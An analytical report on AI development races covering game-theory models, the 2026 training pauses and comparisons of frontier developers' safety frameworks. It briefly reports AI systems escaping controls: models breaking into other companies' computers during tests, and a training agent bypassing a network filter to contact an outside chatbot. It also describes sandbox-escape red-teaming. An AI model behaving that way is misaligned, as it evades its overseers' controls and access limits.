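Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would lose useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They add that inspections might leak secrets and that governments could abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is still worse for freedom, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also concede that governments lack the political will, that a secret project might succeed anyway, and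 that new methods needing less computing power could make the proposal ineffective.

The plan has become harder to carry out. It was meant to stop development before any AI could do much of the work of AI research, because a model that can already do so can help find ways around limits on hardware. Governments would then have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has begun, an agreement made now might need these more intrusive controls, which the 2025 draft was designed to avoid.

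### Racing to set an example

Anthropic justifies building frontier models partly by the example it sets, a strategy it calls the "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies in thezvi that racing to set an example leads a company's rivals to race too. They may copy its safety practices, but they will also try to match its models. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place.

Amodei's evidence for the strategy comes from recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the approach but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to get the job. Even if the effect is real, whether the better practices outweigh the extra speed is a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI or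 Google would have moved without Anthropic. Mowshowitz is pessimistic mainly because he thinks even Anthropic's safety practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require.

### Amodei's replies

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". There is good evidence that a pause is infeasible today, since Trump rejects one and even the draft agreement acknowledges that the political will is missing. But Trump also rejects a compulsory slowdown, so the same objection applies to much of Amodei's own plan. Whether a pause will remain infeasible is uncertain and depends partly on what people like Amodei ask governments to do. His worry about authoritarian states hardly applies to the draft agreement, which would bind China too.

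He also says that a pause would give up great benefits. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, made the same point in a statement against the bill, listing faster medical research, higher productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Evidence shows that AI is already useful, but a halt would forfeit only what future models would add to existing ones, and the value of that addition is a forecast.

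The size of AI's benefits may matter less than how much a halt would reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose that risk is 10% and a 20-year halt would reduce it to 5%. With 8 billion people alive, the halt would save 400 million lives on average, or 20 million per year of delay. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so better AI would have to prevent a third of all deaths, from the first year onwards, to save as many. If the halt reduced the risk by only half a percentage point, it would save 2 million lives per year of delay, and a few medical breakthroughs might save as many. This calculation leaves out every benefit of AI apart from longer lives. It also leaves out future generations, whose interests would favour the halt if it prevented extinction. No experiment can measure how much a halt would reduce the risk, so people who agree about the benefits can still disagree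 about whether to halt.

The last claim, that developers can build AI safely, depends mostly on judgement. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". His estimate of 10 to 25% does not contradict this, because it may allow for the chance that people choose badly. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but those systems have also broken into other companies' computers during tests. Neither the safeguards' success nor the break-ins are much evidence about a model that surpasses the people checking it. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out in time that it could not build a model safely. Amodei's promise to stop in that case would be more credible if the company named in advance the evidence that would make it stop.

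## How competition makes caution costly

Even a company that knew exactly when it should stop might hesitate, because its rivals could carry on. A company that delays a model loses sales and perhaps its lead, while people everywhere share whatever safety the delay brings. Caution is still possible under competition, since several developers held back work in 2026. What would help depends on how competition discourages caution. Sometimes companies need only better information about one another, but in other situations they need an enforced rule.

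### A game for two companies

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Two companies can each go ahead with a more capable model now or wait until its safeguards are better. The table shows what one company gets from each combination of choices, counting everything it cares about, including safety. The same numbers apply to its rival.

| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
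| Company waits | 3 | 0 |
| Company goes ahead | 4 | 1 |

A company that goes ahead gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival waits, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival also goes ahead. Going ahead is better in both cases, so both companies do it and get 1 each, although each would have had 3 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections alone cannot solve it, because even a company that is certain its rival will wait does better by going ahead.

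Now suppose that going ahead alone yields only 2, because the company that built the model bears some of its risk. A company that expects its rival to wait now prefers to wait too. If it thinks the rival will wait with probability p, waiting is worth 3p on average, and going ahead is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Waiting is therefore the better choice when p is above 50%. Economists call this version a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Both companies may still go ahead, but only because each fears that the other will.

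The second game is a problem of trust, which can be solved by evidence that the rival is waiting, and outside evaluators with access to both companies could supply it. The first game needs enforcement. A penalty above 1 for going ahead would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. Going ahead would then yield less than the 3 a company gets by waiting when its rival waits, and less than the 0 it gets by waiting when its rival goes ahead. The penalty could come from a law, customers, courts or the rival itself.

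Companies compete repeatedly, so each can punish a rival that stops waiting. Suppose two companies play the first game repeatedly, and each waits for as long as the other always has. A company that goes ahead gains 1 once and then loses 2 in every later round, because both go ahead from then on. If the chance of another round is always at least one in three, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. The threat of punishment does not deter a company if a single lead could settle the contest. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that very rapid AI development would make the game more like a single round, which gives developers less reason to cooperate.

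They list five things that make cooperation likelier, each of which corresponds to a value in the game. One is greater trust, or a higher p. Two are higher payoffs when both companies wait (3) or when a company waits alone (0). The other two are lower payoffs when a company goes ahead alone (4) or when both do (1). A close race raises the payoff for going ahead alone, while lost customers and lawsuits after a safety failure reduce it. A competitor clause in a safety framework gives a developer a way to avoid the payoff of 0 for waiting alone.

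Askell and colleagues think drug companies avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure make them pay for more of the harm they cause. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, where customers cannot easily judge a model's safety and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. They caution that their argument assumes being first is an advantage. In many markets later entrants do better, because they can use the leader's research and learn more about what customers want.

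### *Racing to the Precipice*

An early model of an AI race shows how the number of competitors and their knowledge of one another affect the danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model has four main quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
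- s is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team has a capability c and a level of precaution s. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's score. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e is the loss from not winning. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

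Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its precautions while the others keep theirs. The easiest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth e × s, so the cut gains it esx/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds x to the risk of disaster, which costs x/n. The gain and the cost balance when

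s = µ/(en)

and the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, teams take full precautions. The model has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies them with µ = 1.

| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
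| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

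Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. In that case, the leader's precautions equal its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. If it took any more, the second team could gain by cutting corners and overtaking it. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.1 takes only 10% of the possible precautions. Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that real leads are small too. The percentages are not forecasts, though, because the model has one finish line, no government and no second chance, and full enmity is an extreme case.

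OpenAI, by contrast, complains that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The two views are compatible because Armstrong and colleagues studied what happens when teams learn one another's capabilities, whereas OpenAI wants to know about safeguards. In the trust game, a company that cannot see its rival's safeguards has less reason to expect restraint.

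OpenAI has so far contributed its perplexity scores, which reveal capability and very little about safeguards. A rival that learns from such scores that it is close behind could speed up its work. Something like this seems to have happened in late 2022. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, Altman told staff to fast-track a competing product after OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and the company released ChatGPT two weeks later. The account relies on four unnamed people, and OpenAI might have released a chatbot soon anyway.

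### When rivals can pace themselves

Firms have more room to cooperate when their race has no finish line. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm's model stays within what safety research can handle, but beyond that point a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

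The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number summarising the risk of disaster in a race that starts at the limit of what is safe.

| Effective hazard | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is stable, and lasting joint restraint is not |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is stable, and constant racing is not |

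At the lower limit, the danger exactly offsets the extra growth both firms get from racing. At the upper limit, it exactly offsets what one firm gains by keeping up with a rival that will not slow down. Between these limits, both firms would prefer that they both slow down, but neither can make that happen alone, so this is again a problem of trust.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Two firms that start level would each get 0.40 for every unit of present profit if both paced forever, and 0.345 if both raced. A leader that slowed down until its rival caught up, and then found that the rival kept racing, would get 0.340, slightly less than by racing. In the cooperative version, the leader gives up its lead by letting its rival catch up, and both then advance at the speed of safety research.

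Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If rivals see a new model only when it is released, a developer that breaks the pattern can build a lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, provided the danger never rises too high, pacing survives only if the gap between internal development and release is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues reach a different conclusion because the teams in their model race only once and cannot punish anyone. In a continuing race, a firm that can see its rival's capability can respond when the rival breaks the pattern. Developers now use their best models internally before release, so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis seems closer to the present situation, and it supports giving evaluators access before release.

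*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion, that companies race however large the catastrophe would be, because the shared loss cancels out of their decision. Suppose that in the first game, both companies suffer an expected loss of 100 if either goes ahead. If its rival goes ahead, a company gets 1 − 100 by going ahead and 0 − 100 by waiting, so going ahead is better by 1. If its rival waits, it gets 4 − 100 by going ahead and 3 by waiting, so waiting is better by 99. With these numbers, a company would wait if it thought its rival had more than a 1% chance of waiting. The paper's result therefore requires each company to be nearly certain that a rival will go ahead, which is more plausible with many developers than with two.

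*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes rivalry from two other reasons firms move quickly: they prefer earlier profits, and they do not bear all of the danger they create. A monopolist would still have both of these reasons, so merging all the developers into one would not guarantee a safe speed.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

There was little sign of restraint before August. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for stock-market listings within the same fortnight.

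OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August the company announced a two-week halt to the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Rivals kept releasing models. 9to5Mac reported xAI's Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The commercial cost of the pause is hard to see, since OpenAI began rolling out its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

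Anthropic took a similar step at about the same time. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, for several weeks. Both companies had their own incidents to deal with, so the timing does not show that either was matching the other. Anthropic still released Fable 5.1 the day after the post.

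Less is known about the Meta delay that Zuckerberg cited in September. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) identifies the model as part of the company's Muse series. The length and cost of the delay are unclear, so it is weak evidence that companies will act alone when caution is expensive.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause other training, evaluation and use of software tools for its most capable models. It said it would restart once it was confident in additional safeguards, but gave no date. OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but did not give a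 figure.

A week after Amodei's first essay on pacing, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum since the launch of Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*. A release is compatible with pacing if the model adds little capability, but this one suggests that commercial pressure had not eased.

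OpenAI also withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after the model failed internal safety evaluations. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) notes that this happened the day before the company's developer conference. At the conference, OpenAI still announced always-on agents powered by the existing Astra, as well as GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched that model on professional tasks and agentic coding at a fifth of the cost per token. GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October. These products must have made up for some of the lost business. Google came closest to taking a similar step when it first released its new Gemini 4 Argon only to people who defend computer systems against attack.

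Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks is the clearest case of caution without an immediate emergency. Amodei said that no incident caused it and that it might last longer, according to Parekh. He also paused the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. He calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The pause in releases may cost more than the training delay, since a finished model could earn money immediately. In a statement the same day, OpenAI mentioned its own September pause but did not promise another. The delay has not ended, so nobody yet knows what rivals will release during it.

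No developer in these cases publicly slowed down because a rival had. The pauses cluster in August and September, but incidents inside each company explain the timing at least as well as reciprocity does. Most pauses of known length lasted weeks, less than the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. A developer can give up a small part of its lead and still be ahead, but these cases don't show that any developer would give up all of it.

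### What a new model is worth

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, helps explain why delays are expensive. The company's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Most customers pay for what they use, and the five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Anthropic's income could therefore fall quickly if a few big customers switched to a rival's newer model.

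Anthropic's costs are hard to cut. Kahn (2026), in *The big takeaways and big questions from Anthropic's S-1*, notes that its customers can switch easily, while Anthropic cannot cancel most of its contracts for computing power. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a tally of up to $807 billion over about a decade, which is about $9.3 billion every six weeks if spread evenly. The actual bill for this winter is probably smaller, because some agreements are conditional and much of the capacity will arrive later. Postponing a training run would not save the rent, though Anthropic could use the spare computers to serve customers, whose demand it is struggling to meet.

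Price competition adds to the pressure. In June Anthropic was earning more than $2 for every dollar it spent on computing power, which left room for a rival to charge less. Kahn cites a report in The Information that OpenAI was already winning customers by doing so. A developer with an ageing model would probably have to cut its prices too.

Better models, more customers and heavier use all raised revenue together, so none of these figures measures the value of a new model alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and expects it to pick up again. OpenAI launched Astra only four weeks before that quarter ended, so the timing does little to show whether customers switched to it.

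Easy switching widens the range in which the outcome depends on trust in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It raises β because a rival's progress takes away more of a firm's profit. If β rises from 1 to 1.5 in their example, the lower limit of the range falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while the upper limit stays at 1. The firms then have less to gain from racing together, but each still has as much reason to keep up with a rival that races.

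By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but thought the rest of pacing had to apply across the industry. In its prospectus, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement. It also warned them that using AI to speed up its research might make its models advance faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Five weeks after filing, it announced the six-week delay and the 14-day wait without any promise from its rivals. Its statements to investors therefore understated what it would do alone, at least for a short time.

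Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private While Anthropic Eyes IPO* (2026) reports Altman's view that going public during a major change in models' capabilities could pressure OpenAI to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. But OpenAI was then seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect returns. Anthropic's seven co-founders asked shareholders for 50.1% of the votes, which the company presented as protection for its safety mission. Such control makes it hard for shareholders to replace cautious managers, but customers can still leave.

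### Whether the market rewards safety

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but he believes his "race to the top" can counteract it. He thinks responsible practices help with recruitment, and that customers and the media sometimes reward them too. He says "race to the top" does not mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

In the first game, a reward above 1 for waiting would have the same effect as a penalty above 1 for going ahead. Hiring is a more plausible source of a reward that large than sales, because skilled researchers are scarce, many care about safety, and they can often judge a company's practices better than outsiders can. Customers are less able to reward caution, for the reasons Askell and colleagues gave, and the prospectus suggests that they can easily leave for a better or cheaper model. A bank may well pay more for a model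 that keeps its data secure, but it gains little directly from paying to reduce a risk that everyone shares.

The reward also shrinks as the strategy succeeds and other developers adopt the practice. Once all of them have, it no longer helps any of them recruit. The public still benefits, but the company that introduced the practice needs a new one to stand out.

Amodei thinks a developer can push others to improve even from behind, though less powerfully than from the lead, and he admits that leading also accelerates AI. He says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to be cautious, but not that it recovers those losses in the market, because then it would have sacrificed little.

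The best example of the race to the top in 2026 is OpenAI's pledge to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model. On the day Anthropic announced its six-week delay, OpenAI asked for shared standards so that cautious developers would not be at a disadvantage.

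## What each developer's safety policy commits it to

The leading developers have not agreed on shared standards, but each has its own safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with one, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. The frameworks follow similar steps but differ in how firmly they bind the company and in what they allow if a rival is less careful.

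### How a safety framework works

Developers have the most practice in tying safeguards to thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. For that risk, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) works roughly as follows:

1. The company names a risk and describes how the harm would come about. Here, someone with an undergraduate science degree uses a model to make and deploy a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
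2. It sets a capability threshold. A model reaches this one if it could help such a person significantly.
3. It tests the model, often with outside experts.
4. It applies safeguards if the model reaches the threshold, or if it can't rule that out. Anthropic filters dangerous requests, exempts some trusted users, pays outsiders to find ways round the filters, and protects the model's parameters from theft.
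5. Someone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, usually on the basis of a written argument called a safety case. At Anthropic the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

Testing has been harder than Anthropic expected. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long trial with real laboratory work, but the results were also ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, from May 2025, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

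The final decision also depends on judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, the company thinks it "somewhat likely" that its other measures would prevent a catastrophe. The policy sets no maximum for the remaining risk but calls for the company to explain why the benefits justify it.

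### What the current versions require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the five main texts. In April 2026, Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to version 3.1, and Meta replaced its earlier policy with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. xAI (2026) revised its framework at the end of June. Where the table cites an older version, the current one may differ.

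| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 2, 15 April 2025 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | 2, April 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cybersecurity; manipulation; misalignment and automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; cybersecurity; loss of control | Malicious use; loss of control |
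| Threshold for automated AI research | AI could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | High: AI helps each researcher as much as a skilled engineer would. Critical: fully automated research | AI speeds progress well beyond historical rates, or could replace any AI research team at similar cost (version 3.0) | No separate threshold known | No separate threshold known |
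| What happens at a threshold | Stronger security, monitoring and alignment checks; a duty to delay only in some cases | High: safeguards before release. Critical: development halts until OpenAI has set suitable standards | An internal body must approve a safety case | High: no release until safeguards lower the risk. Critical: development stops (2025 version) | Release depends on scores in safety tests (2025 version) |
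| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and a trust | Company leaders, with an internal advisory group; a board committee oversees them | An internal governance body | Senior managers (2025 version) | Staff responsible for each risk (2025 version) |
| Training as well as release? | Yes, with few firm duties | Yes, at Critical | Release, and large-scale internal use for AI research | Yes, at the critical level (2025 version) | Covers development as well as release (2025 version) |
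| Competitor clause | A duty to delay only if Anthropic leads or all close rivals are safe | May lower safeguards if a rival's are weaker | Adoption may depend on what others do (version 2.0) | No explicit clause known; the 2025 version counted only harm that a model "uniquely" enabled | None known |

Anthropic and OpenAI both set thresholds for when AI research has become automated enough to be dangerous. OpenAI's Critical threshold applies when a model can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or when the company produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months. Anthropic's applies when progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase, or when models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. Although the baselines differ, a doubling should usually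 come before a fivefold increase, so Anthropic's threshold would probably be reached first. OpenAI's policy commits it more firmly to stopping once its threshold is reached.

Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, better hardware and methods together multiply effective computing power by 9 in a normal year. A year at double speed would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

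Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February, most recently in July. It now says it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. In that case, something else would be holding progress back, and the trend might continue without accelerating. This is reasonable for a test meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But it means METR's November finding, that AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, does not settle whether the company has crossed the threshold. Researchers would also have to compare the current pace of progress with earlier rates.

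None of these thresholds directly limits the pace of AI development. In October Anthropic said it would prepare a policy framework on that pace by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Outsiders have little power under any of the five policies, though Anthropic's comes closest to giving them some. If Anthropic withholds important parts of a risk report on a model that has crossed its automated-research threshold, it must let at least one outside reviewer read those parts and publish a commentary. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and cannot block a model. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls Google's update an improvement, mainly because it adds a new set of capability levels and a stricter security standard, but criticises its thin section on governance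 and continued reliance on internal judgement. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards in OpenAI's 2025 text generally omit how confident the company must be that the safeguards work.

OpenAI now does more than that text requires. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. The company believes frontier models should train without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of sealed environments to find weaknesses first. These practices address the Hugging Face attack more directly than the 2025 thresholds do because they apply before release, but OpenAI could drop them more easily than a published commitment.

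### How competition entered the texts

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, allowed for looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe. A footnote in the October 2024 version went further by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

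Google DeepMind added similar language in February 2025. Version 2.0 of its framework said that some protections do society much less good if only one company adopts them, and that Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on other companies. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, the current framework has a milder version, which says that security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly.

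OpenAI's clause followed in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to confirm that the rival's release has really changed the situation, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition stops two companies with the same clause from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because the one with weaker safeguards can't use it.

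It is unclear whether this clause will survive. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No finished text seems to have appeared by early December.

Meta took rivals into account less openly. Its 2025 framework reserved the critical level for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Once one developer has released a model with a dangerous ability, a second model with the same ability may no longer count as unique, so the threshold can work like a competitor clause.

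### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made the largest change. According to PC Gamer, the original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

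Anthropic's current policy keeps a firm duty to delay in only two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". In the second, all the competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic must match them.

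Anthropic will most likely face a situation between these, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. The policy does not require a delay in that case, although the company says it would strongly consider one. A single careless rival releases Anthropic from the duty to match the others. If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publish its reasoning about them and report what it has done to promote regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the decision.

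Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It could not tell with confidence when a model had crossed a threshold, and the US government had become less interested in regulating AI. Some of the protections it expected to need were also beyond what any single company could provide. For example, a study by the research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

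Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Mowshowitz accepts that admitting the change was better than quietly breaking the old policy, but argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the promise, and that withdrawing it makes later agreements between companies and governments harder. In a companion piece, he calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. That goes a little too far, since the rules on reports, reviews and approvals are commitments, though they govern how Anthropic decides more than what it decides.

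The company has since been more cautious than its policy seems to require. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it postponed its next model. Amodei will decide whether to extend the delay based on whether Anthropic is "satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Under the old policy, readers could have predicted a pause from the test results, but now they have to guess what Amodei will find satisfactory.

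### The case for competitor clauses

Anthropic's main defence is that a cautious developer loses influence if it falls behind. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would have less influence on public policy and could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The company wrote in the same policy that this situation had not yet arisen. If the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, as Amodei believes, it also matters which developers are still at the frontier.

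It is also arguably more honest for a company to state in advance when a promise lapses than to make an unconditional promise it may break under enough pressure. Such a clause can even encourage caution. Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors gives them some assurance that it will not take advantage of their restraint, but only if they can trust it to judge their safeguards fairly.

The argument that weaker safeguards add little risk when a rival's are already weak is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so if a rival's model already does, strict filters on a second model prevent little harm. With loss of control, each model can fail independently. Suppose a rival's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A well-protected second model with a 0.1% chance brings the total to about 2.1%,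 but if its developer weakens its protections to the rival's level, the total rises to almost 4%. OpenAI's clause covers biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement alike, although its condition about overall risk should exclude the worst cases.

The claim about influence is hard to test. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back work for weeks in 2026 without any obvious loss of standing, but a year-long halt might be different. The company making the claim also benefits commercially if people accept it. Its case would be stronger if it said what it expects to achieve with its influence, and by when, so that others could compare the results with the added risk.

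### One model under different frameworks

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, its first, and it began releasing Astra two days later.

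A Critical rating thus changed the conditions of release without preventing it. The ordinary version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. In November OpenAI also released GPT-6 Cyber, which has the same rating, to a small group of vetted security customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

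The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. The framework did not define those safeguards, so the company wrote the standard when it already had the model that needed to meet it. That may have been unavoidable with a new kind of risk, but it leaves outsiders with no earlier standard against which to compare the decision.

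The same hacking skills would not cross any of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy, because none of them concerns cybersecurity. Astra would cross one only if it could also automate research or sabotage important systems. Anthropic has withheld models because of their hacking abilities, but releasing such a model would not break any commitment tied to its thresholds.

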